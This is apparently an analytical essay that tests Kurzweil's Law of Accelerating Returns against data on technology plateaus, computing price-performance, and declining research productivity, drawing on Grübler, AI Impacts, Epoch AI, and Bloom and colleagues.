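Aircraft engines followed Kurzweil's pattern closely. Grübler estimated that piston engines had a ceiling of 3,800 horsepower, and the last generation reached 90 percent of it. Jets followed a second S-curve of the same duration, with its midpoint exactly thirty years after that of the first. Piston engines still had some room for improvement when jets appeared, so there was no long gap between the two.

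Grübler also expected jets, air traffic and the productivity of airliners to level off. More than three decades later, the ceilings he predicted can be checked.

| Measure | Grübler's estimated ceiling | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Thrust of a jet engine | 29,000 kg | About 61,000 kg in a 2017 test |
| World air traffic | 289 billion tonne-km a year | Roughly 1,000 billion in 2019 |
| Productivity of an airliner | 1.2 million passenger-km per hour | Still about half a million |

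The errors are large and go in both directions. Engine makers doubled the supposed maximum thrust while still using jet engines. Traffic grew to more than three times its predicted ceiling, which Grübler had given a 90 percent chance of lying between 243 and 335 billion. Airliners stopped well short of their predicted ceiling. The Airbus A380, introduced in 2007, carries about 500 passengers in a typical layout, no more than the figure Grübler used for the 747.

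Grübler had suggested that a new wave of traffic after 2000 might depend on much faster aircraft, perhaps flying at five or more times the speed of sound. Airlines instead bought more of the same kinds of planes. The world had about 8,000 commercial aircraft in the 1980s and now has more than 25,000.

### Cheaper and safer flight

The cost of flying kept falling after speeds levelled off. In the United States, the inflation-adjusted cost fell from about 28 cents per passenger-mile in the mid-1920s to less than 5 cents in the mid-1980s. It halved roughly every 24 years, and the oil crises of the 1970s did not interrupt the decline. Some of the saving came from competition and fuller planes, and some from better engines and larger aircraft.

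Safety improved much faster. The MIT statistician Arnold Barnett and a colleague estimated that the risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. The risk halved about every nine years, which is coincidentally how long aircraft speed took to double before speed records stopped being broken.

These gains should count as progress, because Kurzweil's preferred measure is price-performance and passengers care more about safety than about arriving an hour earlier. But almost every technology is still improving in some way, and anyone who picks the measure after seeing the results can always find one that is still rising or one that has stopped. A fair test has to fix the measure in advance. Measured by speed, the aeroplane has been mature for fifty years.

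A cost that halves every 24 years falls about 18-fold in a century, which is valuable but far too slow for Kurzweil's forecast that the twenty-first century will bring a thousand times as much change as the twentieth. Flying became 39 times safer in about half a century, but so few passengers now die that further safety gains cannot transform travel much more.

### Eighteen plateaus

To find out how common such stops are, AI Impacts examined eleven series, including land speed, bridge spans and the efficiency of steam power plants. The series contain 23 periods of progress, lasting 5 to 78 years and averaging 20, and 18 plateaus, lasting 5 to 53 years and averaging 21. The technologies spent about 45 percent of the time on plateaus.

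Jeffrey Heninger, the main author, identified the plateaus by eye, without statistical analysis. Two of the eighteen were only slowdowns. Much can depend on judgement. For tractors, AI Impacts treats fuel efficiency as flat from 1940 to 1970, whereas Cantley and Sahal described it as rising throughout the century.

Fourteen of the plateaus ended within the data, which suggests that maturity is rarely final, but the choice of series seems to have made restarts look more common than they are. Eight of the series came from an AI Impacts project that was looking for sudden jumps in technology, and only one of those finishes on a plateau. The other three, for tractors, locomotives and steam plants, came from Sahal's work, and all finish on one. However, Sahal's series stop by 1970, so they can't show whether progress resumed later.

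The survey can also miss plateaus that began at the end of a data series. Its land-speed data end in 1997, when a British jet car reached 763 miles per hour, and nobody has gone faster since.

Of these technologies, particle accelerators come closest to Kurzweil's envelope. Physicists, who use them to smash particles together, have repeatedly replaced one type of machine with another that reached higher energies. Beam energy rose by a factor of 100,000 between 1930 and 1960, doubling about every 1.8 years. In 1960 the most powerful machine, at Brookhaven in New York, accelerated protons to 33 billion electronvolts. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva reached 6.8 trillion in 2022, about 200 times as much, so after 1960 beam energy doubled only about every eight years.

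That comparison is a little unfair to modern machines, which collide two beams head-on and waste less of the energy. The energy available in a collision has doubled about every six years since 1960, which is still more than three times the earlier doubling time. New methods kept arriving, but the machines also became bigger and more expensive. The Large Hadron Collider sits in a tunnel 27 km around, and the US Congress cancelled a more powerful American machine in 1993 after its estimated cost soared. A succession of paradigms can therefore keep raising the envelope, but more slowly than before.

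The maximum intensity of artificial light rose much less steadily. Grace found that it increased by about half a percent a year until 1943, when researchers produced a brilliant flash in argon gas, and then by an average of 90 percent a year for 65 years. But no one set a new record in the first 17 of those years. Lasers then raised the maximum by a factor of ten billion in 16 years, and it did not rise again for another 19.

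The second plateau occurred because stronger pulses would have damaged the lasers' own components. In 1985 Donna Strickland and Gérard Mourou found a way round this by stretching a pulse in time, amplifying it while it was weak, then compressing it again. Lasers began setting records again about ten years later. This fits Kurzweil's account of a new method overcoming the limits of an old one, but anyone who had extended the laser trend from 1976 would have been badly wrong for two decades.

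Tall structures have had the longest pause. The Egyptians raised the record to 146.5 metres within about a century, and nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years, until the spire of Lincoln Cathedral in 1311. A modern period of rapid growth in height ended in 1963 with a television mast in North Dakota. The next major advance came in 2009 with the Burj Khalifa in Dubai.

Engineers could probably have built higher before 2009. American regulators discouraged masts much above 2,000 feet, and few people had a reason to pay for taller ones. Lienhard left out building heights and bridge spans because engineers rarely pursue size for its own sake. Building height therefore reflects money and demand more than the limits of construction.

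Ship size also grew at an accelerating rate and then reached a plateau, although larger ships were physically possible. Grace noticed that the size of British warships followed a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. In 1858 the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel launched the Great Eastern, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It rarely found enough cargo or passengers and lost money for years. Nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

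### Do newer technologies improve faster?

Lienhard's study offers Kurzweil better support. Lienhard examined fourteen technologies, from medieval clocks to integrated circuits, and found that each improved at a constant exponential rate until it was complete or replaced. The accuracy of mechanical clocks, for example, doubled roughly every thirty years for more than five centuries. Electrical and atomic clocks, which were far more accurate, then replaced them.

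But the rates differed between technologies. Those that began before the 1830s typically took about 28 years to double, and those that began later improved faster and faster. In terms of doubling time, Lienhard's formula for the later group is

doubling time = 27.7 years × e^(-(year of origin - 1832)/35.8)

so the doubling time halves for every 25 years by which a technology's origin is later. Lienhard connects the change to the arrival of professional engineers and industrial research laboratories, after which technology "began to breed more technology".

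The overall pace of improvement could then increase even though established technologies like the railway never improved faster than before, because each new technology would improve faster than the one it replaced.

The formula has not held up since 1979. It predicts that lithium-ion batteries, which went on sale in 1991, should have doubled in quality every four months. Their price fell by about 97 percent over the following 27 years, halving roughly every five years. For a device invented in 2026, the formula predicts a doubling time of between six and seven weeks.

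The sample was likely to exaggerate the trend. In 1979, technologies from the 1940s or 1950s had records of only about thirty years, so the ones that had improved dramatically stood out, and those that had started slowly were easy to overlook. Lienhard's definitions also make the constant rate hard to disprove, because he no longer expects a technology to follow the curve once it is "complete", meaning that further inventions can't improve it indefinitely. Steam power fits the curve well until about 1850, when its efficiency began to flatten.

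Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, later found evidence for the milder claim that newer technologies tend to improve faster. They studied 25 technologies from six markets. But Moore's law did not fit all the technologies even within a single market.

### Steps and waits

In 2005 the marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tracked the performance of fourteen technologies used in computer memory, monitors, printers and data transfer to test whether each followed a single S-curve. Most did not. Performance typically stayed flat for years, jumped, and then stayed flat again, and rival technologies sometimes overtook each other more than once.

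Sood and Tellis describe, for example, how gas-discharge lamps stagnated for years and lost their lead to arc-discharge lamps, which improved every few years. After almost twenty years, gas-discharge lamps improved substantially and regained the lead. A manufacturer who mistook the first plateau for the top of an S-curve would have abandoned the technology that eventually led.

In the 2012 study, Sood and colleagues turned this pattern into a forecasting model called Step And Wait, which estimates the size of the next improvement and how long it will take to arrive. They report that it predicted performance better than the exponential and the usual S-curves did. They also found that when more technologies compete in a market, improvements become smaller and less frequent, possibly because money and researchers are spread more thinly. A long list of candidates to succeed the silicon chip,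 like Kurzweil's in 2001, therefore has a disadvantage as well as advantages.

Technologies can improve in steps with long waits between them, so a flat stretch doesn't prove that a technology has reached its ceiling. Gas-discharge lamps and lasers both started improving again after about twenty years, and train speeds are still rising two centuries after the first railways. Grübler's figures for jet engines show that even a ceiling estimated from a curve that fits the data well can be wrong by a factor of two.

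Long plateaus are just as much a problem for Kurzweil, whose argument requires each successor to arrive before progress has stalled for long. If a technology that has been doubling every two years stops improving for 21 years, the average plateau in the AI Impacts survey, it ends up about 1,400 times below its old trend. Even if a new method then restores the old rate of improvement, the technology will stay 1,400 times below that trend unless it grows faster than before. Aircraft speed has not yet started improving again.

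## Has computing kept to Kurzweil's curve?

Computing is where the Law of Accelerating Returns ought to do best. Kurzweil had more data on it than on anything else, and the formula he fitted to his 49 machines gives a definite figure for every later year. The number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys is

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year - 1900)/100) - 11)

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time |
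|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 1.2 years |
| 2010 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 1.1 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 0.9 years |
| 2025 | 5.0 × 10^16 | 0.9 years |

From 2000 to 2025 this is a 20-million-fold gain. Kurzweil concluded that $1,000 would buy the computing power of a human brain around 2023. He estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. That estimate may be badly wrong, but his hardware forecast doesn't depend on it.

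### What $1,000 buys

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimates the performance per dollar of AI chips by dividing the total performance of all the chips sold each quarter by their total price. Performance per dollar rose 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years, and reached 1.4 × 10^12 "bit-operations" per second. This unit multiplies each operation by the number of bits in the numbers involved, so a sixteen-bit multiplication counts twice as much as an eight-bit one. In eight-bit operations, which are common in AI, $1,000 bought about 1.75 × 10^14 per second, while Kurzweil's formula gives nearly 300 times as much.

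An average is a slightly unfair test, because Kurzweil's curve follows the best machine available at each date. The best chip in Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e, does better. Kurzweil also gave a newer figure in Science Friday's radio interview *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), where he put the latest point on his chart at 135 billion calculations per second per dollar.

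| Hardware | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Kurzweil's formula | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest machine on Kurzweil's chart, 2023 | 1.35 × 10^14 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 80 times |
| Average AI chip, late 2025 | 1.75 × 10^14 | 5.0 × 10^16 | 290 times |
| TPU v6e, 2025 | 4.5 × 10^14 | 5.0 × 10^16 | 110 times |

*Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) likewise finds that Kurzweil's data for 2023 fall two orders of magnitude short of his forecast. The gap looks milder when measured in time, at six to eight years. The average AI chip of late 2025 matches the formula's value for mid-2017, and the TPU v6e matches its value for late 2018. If performance per dollar keeps doubling every 1.7 years, $1,000 of hardware will reach Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power between 2035 and 2038.

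Inflation explains a little of the gap. Consumer prices in the United States have nearly doubled since 2000, so if Kurzweil meant dollars of that year, the shortfalls are a little over half as large as the table shows. Most other adjustments would widen the gap. Epoch AI's prices cover only the chip and its card, whereas Kurzweil priced whole computers. The performance figures are theoretical peaks that real programs seldom reach. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), a similar series for graphics chips, also leaves out electricity and cooling.

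Chip makers' profits also affect performance per dollar. Nvidia, which sells most AI chips, charges far more than they cost to make, while Epoch AI prices Google's chips at roughly what Google pays its manufacturers. That is partly why Google's TPU v6e offers about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's best chip. Even if Nvidia gave up all its profit, the saving would fall far short of closing a hundredfold gap.

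### What counts as a calculation

A chip's measured speed depends on which operations one counts. Nvidia's H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 eight-bit operations per second but only about 7 × 10^13 ordinary 32-bit ones, a thirtyfold difference. Shorter numbers need less circuitry, and chip designers have put most of their effort into the short formats that AI uses.

Counting eight-bit operations therefore favors Kurzweil, but it also matches what he had in mind. In the 2001 essay he noted that his figures from 2000 onward assumed the simple calculations of a neural network, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than those of an ordinary processor. Even on the most lenient count, which treats every operation on a single bit as a calculation, $1,000 would have bought 1.4 × 10^15 calculations per second in late 2025, 1/36 of what he forecast.

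A defender could instead use the hundredfold allowance to lower the forecasts, but they would then closely match 2023 and not 2000. Dividing the 2023 forecast by 100 gives about 10^14 ordinary calculations per second for $1,000, and an AMD graphics card that cost $270 that year could do 8 × 10^13 per $1,000. Dividing the 2000 forecast by 100 gives only 25 million, when home computers were already doing hundreds of millions. The allowance can't apply in 2023 and not in 2000 unless the formula was wrong about the growth in between.

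### From a curve to a straight line

In 2001 Kurzweil was surprised that his points bent upward on a logarithmic chart. In the 2024 interview he described the same measure as "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph". His book *The Singularity is Nearer* also describes the trend from 1939 to 2023 as roughly straight. A straight line means ordinary exponential growth, without the rising rate that once distinguished his law from Moore's. He still says that progress is accelerating, most recently in MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025), but this chart no longer supports that claim.

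Kurzweil's own numbers show that computing fell behind his formula after about 2005. A dollar bought 0.000007 calculations per second in 1939 and 135 billion in 2023. According to the book, it bought about 11,200 times as much computing in the early 2020s as in 2005, which implies about 12 million calculations per second in 2005. Performance per dollar therefore doubled every 1.6 years from 1939 to 2005, almost exactly as the formula predicts. From 2005 to 2023 it doubled every 1.3 years, while the formula predicts every year. Over those eighteen years, performance per dollar grew about 11,200 times, compared with about 220,000 times under the formula.

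The fall in doubling time from 1.6 years to 1.3 may reflect a change in the kind of operation counted rather than acceleration. *Halfway to the Singularity* identifies the last machine in Kurzweil's data as Google's TPU v5e, a specialized AI chip that can do 393 trillion eight-bit operations per second. Kurzweil's figure makes sense if he counted those operations and assumed a price of about $2,900. The computers of 2005 typically worked on numbers of at least 32 bits. If an eight-bit operation counts as a quarter of a 32-bit one, the doubling time since 2005 is still 1.6 years, which means no acceleration.

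Kurzweil is not always careful with these figures. In the interview he called the total gain since 1939 "75-quadrillionfold", but 135 billion divided by 0.000007 is about 19 quadrillion. The larger number fits the half a trillion calculations per second he gave for an Nvidia chip in a TED talk (transcribed by The Singju Post). If that speed is also per dollar, it is about 1/46 of the formula's value for 2024.

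Kurzweil also told Science Friday that human-level AI would need about a trillion calculations per second, a speed he expected computers to reach in 2029. If he meant a trillion per dollar, as on his chart, performance per dollar has to double only every two years from 2023. The 2001 formula gives more than a thousand times that figure for 2029. Kurzweil has kept his date for human-level AI, but that date no longer depends on the hardware growth he once predicted.

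### A defence of the rising rate

Some defenders of Kurzweil's curve think he gave it up too soon. In 2023 they argued that the usual estimates of doubling times, two to three years, cover only the era of graphics chips. Any single paradigm follows an S-curve and slows down, they said, so a trend drawn through one paradigm will always look too pessimistic. They preferred a curve that had held since 1900, which led them to expect computing to become roughly a thousand times cheaper by 2030, compared with ten times on an ordinary exponential. They also argued that any ten-year forecast made in the last hundred years using an ordinary exponential would have been too low.

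This argument about method is reasonable and follows directly from Kurzweil's theory, but its claim that the curve had held is weak. On a chart that covers more than twenty orders of magnitude, a hundredfold shortfall takes up less than a tenth of the height and looks like ordinary scatter. The defenders cited the AMD card as a recent machine close to the trend, yet it is about 140 times below the value the formula gives.

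Critics replied that transistors can't be smaller than atoms and that chips will run into limits on heat. The defenders answered that prices can fall even if chips stop getting faster, because factories become more efficient and sell in greater volume. That is possible in principle, but it hasn't happened so far. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's GB300 costs 5.5 times as much, after inflation, as its P100 did in 2016, but is about 200 times as powerful. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold in nine years. It again doubled every 1.7 years, while the formula gives a gain of about 770-fold for the same period.

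Defenders of Kurzweil's law have a better argument from history. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) reports Nordhaus's finding that computing power per dollar grew by less than 30 percent a year in the 1960s and 1970s, then by about 80 percent a year in the 1980s and 1990s. Anyone who declared in 1979 that fast growth had ended would have been wrong. But this also means the rate never rose as smoothly as the formula suggests. And computing is now so far below Kurzweil's curve that performance per dollar would have to double about every six months for ten years to rejoin it by 2035.

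### Where the slowdown came from

Two different things slowed down, at different times. The speed of a single processor came first. A chip's heat depends on the electrical capacitance C of its transistors, the voltage V, and the frequency f at which they switch:

power = C × V² × f

The old scaling rules worked because capacitance and voltage both fell whenever transistors shrank, which made up for the higher frequency and the larger number of transistors. Around 2004 engineers could no longer lower the voltage, because transistors would leak too much current when switched off. With the voltage fixed, another round of shrinking and speeding up would have doubled the heat from every square millimetre, so designers largely stopped raising the frequency. The fastest desktop processors ran at 3.8 billion cycles per second in 2004 and at just over 6 billion twenty years later.

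Chip makers used their extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. That helps only with work that several cores can share. If a fraction p of a program can run in parallel on n cores, the program speeds up by

1 / ((1 - p) + p/n)

If 95 percent of a program's work can run in parallel, sixteen cores make the program about nine times faster than one core does, and no number of cores can make it more than twenty times faster.

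Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, measured how this affected price-performance by matching chip prices to the results of standard tests based on real applications. They allowed the trend to change in 2005 and 2015. The tests measure how fast a machine finishes one task and how many tasks it completes in a given time. The second measure, throughput, favors chips with many cores. The table converts their rates for throughput, and for graphics chips, into doubling times. The paper's tables label these rates as percentages, but the figures are hundredths of a base-ten logarithm, so the actual rates of improvement are more than twice those labelled.

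| Period | Ordinary processors (throughput) | Graphics chips (32-bit) | AI chips (Epoch AI) | Kurzweil's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 1.2 years | | | 1.2 years |
| 2005–2015 | 2.8 years | 2.1 years | | 1.1 years |
| 2015–2022 | 6.5 years | 3.7 years | | 1.0 years |
| 2023–2025 | | | 1.7 years | 0.9 years |

Ordinary processors kept pace with the formula for the first five years of the century, then fell behind. They did worse on single tasks, where the cost of a given speed in decimal arithmetic rose by about 15 percent a year after 2015. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and the shortages after 2020 may have contributed. Their sample consists mainly of expensive servers, so cheap laptops and phones may have done better.

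They conclude that the cost of computing, including graphics chips and cloud computing, began to fall more slowly only in the mid-2010s. The slowdown appears to start earlier in their own figures. The rate of decline roughly halves after 2005 in all three of their combined indices, which give graphics chips different weights.

AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) found a similarly slow stretch. The cheapest graphics chips were taking 10 to 16 years to improve tenfold, compared with about four years over the previous quarter century. AI Impacts warns that its sources were inconsistent and that researchers mostly looked for mistakes when a result seemed unbelievable, which makes believable mistakes more likely to remain. But its separate check, which used test performance instead of manufacturers' specifications, gave a doubling time of 3.7 years, the same as Coyle and Hampton's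 for 2015 to 2022.

### Transistors that stopped getting cheaper

The other slowdown was in the fall of transistor costs. Each new generation of manufacturing used to cut the cost of a transistor by about 30 percent. In 2014 Or-Bach announced that this had ended with the 28-nanometre generation. He had a commercial interest in saying so, since he runs a company developing three-dimensional chips, but Milind Shah, Google's head of chip packaging, reached the same conclusion at an engineering conference in 2023. According to TechSpot's *Google manager claims Moore's Law has been dead for 10 years*, Shah's chart showed the price of 100 million logic gates staying flat after that generation.

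*Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, from the consultancy Creative Strategies, goes further and finds that cost per transistor has begun to rise in the latest chip generations. Manufacturers keep shrinking transistors anyway because customers will pay for chips that do more work in less space and with less power.

An end to falling transistor costs is a bigger problem for Kurzweil than the end of rising clock speeds. If a transistor costs the same in every generation, chip designers can improve price-performance only by getting more work out of each transistor. There are many ways to do that, and designers have used several at once.

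### Graphics chips, AI chips and shorter numbers

Designers built graphics processing units (GPUs) to draw video games, which means doing the same simple arithmetic for millions of points on a screen. GPUs were already well suited to neural networks, which need even more of the same kind of arithmetic, almost all of which can run in parallel. Researchers began using GPUs for AI around 2010, and Google later designed its tensor processing units (TPUs) solely for AI.

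These chips do more because they devote more of their area to arithmetic. An ordinary processor also needs circuitry to predict which instruction comes next, fetch data it may need and switch between unrelated tasks. In Stanford lecture slides from 2026, the computer scientist John Hennessy compares one of Intel's processor cores with Google's second TPU. The Intel core uses 30 percent of its area for control and 21 percent for arithmetic, compared with 2 percent and 39 percent for the TPU.

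Designers also made chips faster by using shorter numbers. Epoch AI explains that the number of bits per value largely determines how many operations a given area of chip can perform each second. Neural networks tolerate rounding errors well, so designers moved from 32 bits to 16, then to 8 and even 4. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* finds growth of 36 percent a year at a fixed 16 bits, with shorter formats and dedicated circuits for neural networks adding to that. But designers can't keep shortening numbers for long, because halving an 8-bit number three times leaves a single bit.

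Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.5 years for GPUs in general and every 2.1 years for the models that AI researchers use. Both rates are slightly slower than Moore's law and far slower than "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, which Coyle and Hampton give as a doubling of GPU performance every 1.08 years. Huang's law would match Kurzweil's formula quite well, but it describes performance rather than performance per dollar, and each new generation has cost buyers more.

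### The forecast of a sixth paradigm

Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that Moore's law would "die a dignified death no later than the year 2019", when transistor features would be a few atoms wide. By the usual definition of Moore's law he was wrong, because transistor counts are still rising. Nvidia's main AI chip of 2024 has 208 billion transistors on two joined pieces of silicon. The switching part of a leading transistor is still more than ten nanometres long, or dozens of atoms. But Kurzweil valued Moore's law because more transistors meant faster and cheaper computing. The gains in speed had mostly ended by about 2005, and the fall in cost had mostly ended by about 2014.

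Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits to take over, and they have in memory. Makers of flash memory, which stores the files in phones and laptops, have stacked its cells in layers since 2013 and now sell chips with more than 300 layers. AI chips also sit beside stacks of ordinary working memory. But the circuits that calculate remain almost entirely flat, and nobody sells computers made from the carbon nanotubes he favoured. Hennessy's slides list three-dimensional integration as a possible direction after 2025.

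Heat is the main obstacle to three-dimensional circuits. The brain, Kurzweil's model for them, runs on about 20 watts, spread through more than a litre of tissue. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, mostly in a piece of silicon about three centimetres across. A stack of ten such chips would have to shed up to 7,000 watts through almost the same surface. Memory is easier to stack because most of its cells are idle at any moment.

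*122 years of Moore's Law Tesla AI update* (2021) extends Kurzweil's chart and correctly describes the frontier as passing from ordinary processors to GPUs and then to chips designed for neural networks. Kurzweil's admirers have suggested that these chips are a successor to the integrated circuit, but calling them new paradigms is generous. Kurzweil's earlier paradigms each used a different kind of switch or a different way of making it, whereas GPUs and TPUs are integrated circuits and mostly come from the same factories as ordinary processors. In his 2024 interview, Kurzweil listed relays, transistors and integrated circuits, but no later paradigm.

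The fifth paradigm has lasted longer than Kurzweil expected, and designers have extended it by making chips less general-purpose. This supports his belief that engineers find ways around obstacles, but not his belief that a new paradigm brings faster growth than the last, because no new one has taken over.

### More chips, and dearer memory

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is still growing, by a factor of 2.5 a year. Better performance per dollar accounts for a factor of 1.49, which leaves a factor of about 1.68 for increased spending. Quarterly spending on the chips in Epoch AI's sample rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025.

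Spending had made up for slower hardware before. In 2001 Kurzweil expected a supercomputer to match his estimate of the human brain's computing power by 2010. One did in 2013, only three years late, because governments paid for very large machines.

The recent boom is also a rough test of Kurzweil's model, in which growth in spending makes the rate of improvement rise. Spending on AI chips rose about sixteenfold in less than three years, yet performance per dollar grew at about the same rate as it had between the P100 and the GB300. The effect could still come, because new chips take years to design. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar grew by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled in a year, but it attributes the jump to buyers switching to a new generation of Nvidia chips, so the jump can't show that the long-run rate has risen.

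Memory has improved more slowly than processors. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* finds that the performance of AI hardware doubles about every 2.3 years, while its memory capacity and data transfer speed double only about every four years. At those rates, calculation becomes about 20 times faster over ten years and data transfer about five times faster. Engineers call this gap the "memory wall". Faster arithmetic adds little to a chip that is idle much of the time because data arrives too slowly, so the peak figures on a price-performance chart increasingly overstate the performance a buyer gets.

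Memory also became more expensive in 2026. AI companies bought so much of it that other manufacturers faced a shortage, which raised the prices of phones and computers.

A shortage is not a technological limit, and memory makers have strong reasons to build more factories. But a factory takes years to build, and until new ones open, the extra spending mainly raises prices. Kurzweil's model leaves out this delay. In his model, growth in spending makes computing get cheaper faster, but in 2026 it had made computing more expensive for people buying ordinary phones and laptops.

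## Is progress bought with ever more research?

A technology can keep improving exponentially even as progress gets harder. If its performance doubles every two years while more and more researchers work on it, each researcher contributes less and less to the pace. The trend then depends on a growing workforce, and progress will slow when the workforce stops growing. Kurzweil's charts can't show whether this is happening, because they plot the results of research but not the effort.

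### Eighteen times as many researchers

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared results with effort in several industries, using the ratio

research productivity = annual growth rate / number of researchers

They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers, so that pay rises would not count as extra effort.

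Moore's law is their best-known case. Transistor density doubled every two years, a steady logarithmic growth rate of 35 percent a year. But maintaining that pace required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or nearly 7 percent a year.

Other fields followed the same pattern. Soybean yields kept growing at about the same rate, while research effort on crops grew by a factor of 6 to 24, depending on which research one counts. Each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. Research productivity at companies listed on the American stock market fell by an average of about 10 percent a year.

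For the American economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years, so the country had to double its research effort that often to keep growth steady. About 1 percent of American workers are researchers. If that share doubled every 13 years, every worker would be a researcher within 90 years.

### Percentages and head counts

The measure of research productivity compares a percentage growth rate with the number of researchers, and Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions that benchmark. One year of Moore's law added about 1,000 transistors to a microprocessor in 1971 and about 24 billion fifty years later. Measured in transistors added per researcher, productivity rose more than a millionfold.

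Michael Webb, one of Bloom's co-authors, has replied that discoveries usually bring percentage gains. If a new material makes transistors 5 percent shorter, about 5 percent more of them fit on a chip, whether it held a thousand before or a billion. This is a good argument for chips, though discoveries may not work that way in every field. The cancer figures don't depend on it, because they are in years of life rather than percentages. Kurzweil's law is a claim about percentage growth, so percentages are the right measure for testing it.

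Another objection is that nobody should have expected research productivity to stay constant. If 18 times as many researchers had produced 18 times the growth rate, transistor counts would now double every six weeks. Kurzweil's model of progress predicts this, though it would have astonished everyone in the industry.

### The growth equation

Economists describe the link between effort and progress with the equation

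dA/dt = c × S × A^φ

where A is the level of technology, S is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent φ describes how existing technology affects the search for more. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = c × S × A^(φ - 1)

If φ is below 1, growth slows as technology advances, unless effort keeps growing. If φ equals 1, constant effort produces exponential growth, and growing effort raises the growth rate. If φ is above 1, the growth rate rises even with constant effort, and A becomes infinite in finite time.

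The economist Paul Romer assumed in 1990 that φ was 1. In 1995 Charles Jones, another of Bloom's co-authors, proposed a value below 1, because the number of researchers had risen substantially while economic growth had stayed about the same.

The Moore's law figures give an estimate of φ. For a technology to keep improving at a constant percentage rate, research effort has to grow at (1 - φ) times that rate. Effort grew by about 7 percent a year and transistor density by 35 percent, so 1 - φ is about 0.2 and φ is about 0.8.

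Suppose that chip research now stops expanding and the same number of people carry on. If g is the growth rate at the start, the solution is

A(t) = (1 + (1 - φ) × g × t)^(1/(1 - φ))

The table shows the improvement for a technology that starts out growing at 35 percent a year.

| Years of constant effort | φ = 0.8 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5-fold | 5.8-fold | 8.6-fold |
| 10 | 14-fold | 33-fold | 410-fold |
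| 20 | 80-fold | 1,100-fold | infinite since year 14 |
| 30 | 290-fold | 36,000-fold | infinite since year 14 |

If φ is 0.8, progress slows but never stops. The growth rate falls from 35 percent to about 21 percent after ten years and 11 percent after thirty, when a doubling takes six years instead of two. Someone who buys a new computer every few years would still notice the improvement, but the total improvement over the thirty years would be less than a hundredth of what the old trend would have produced.

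Kurzweil's model sets φ at exactly 1, which is why exponential growth in spending produces a double exponential in it. With φ below 1, the same growth in spending gives a different result. If effort grows at rate k, the growth rate of technology settles at

k / (1 - φ)

and stays there. For chips that is 7 percent divided by 0.2, or 35 percent a year. A double exponential in the long run therefore needs either a φ of 1 or effort that itself grows faster than exponentially. The record of transistor counts, a straight line on a logarithmic plot despite 18 times the effort, fits the lower value much better.

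*Draft for comment*, a post on the Progress Forum, notes that Bloom's findings need not mean progress will stop as ideas get harder to find. Under the same formula, growth can stay constant as long as research effort keeps growing.

The estimate of 0.8 assumes that productivity fell only because ideas got harder to find, but some of the fall may come from crowding. Researchers in a large field duplicate each other's work, and a field that expands 18-fold probably can't keep hiring people as good as its first recruits. Economists allow for this by replacing S with S^λ, where λ is below 1. If λ is 0.75, φ for chips rises to about 0.85, and thirty years of constant effort improve chips about 550-fold instead of 290-fold. In the extreme case, where the extra researchers contributed nothing, the industry could stop expanding research without slowing down. The Moore's law data can't separate the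 two explanations, because effort and technology both rose smoothly over the same years.

### Are ideas the problem?

Bloom and colleagues mostly infer the supply of ideas from the growth that follows. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tried to count ideas directly. They matched patents to all American private firms with employees from 1977 onwards, and found that patents per dollar of research spending had risen. Two measures of patent quality, citations by other firms and "breakthrough" patents, had also risen.

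They also found that in the late 1970s, a firm that increased its research spending by 10 percent typically gained 2.6 percent more patents. By the 2010s, the same increase brought 4.8 percent more. The link between a firm's patents and its later productivity growth did not weaken either. However, the part of firms' growth that was unrelated to their own patents declined.

The result depends heavily on which firms are counted. Among publicly traded companies alone, patents per research dollar did fall, and Bloom's average for firms comes from such companies. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a study of American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, also finds that the returns to research rose sharply. It infers that research became obsolete faster as technological rivalry between firms increased. That could reconcile the two sets of findings. If each firm's new product quickly displaces a rival's,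 every firm may have reason to spend more on research even though the industry advances no faster.

Patents are an imperfect count of ideas because many valuable ideas are never patented and the patent office's standards change. Fort and colleagues account for changes that affect all firms at once, but they acknowledge that unpatented ideas may matter more for growth. Their results don't affect the Moore's law case, where Bloom and colleagues measured the technology directly.

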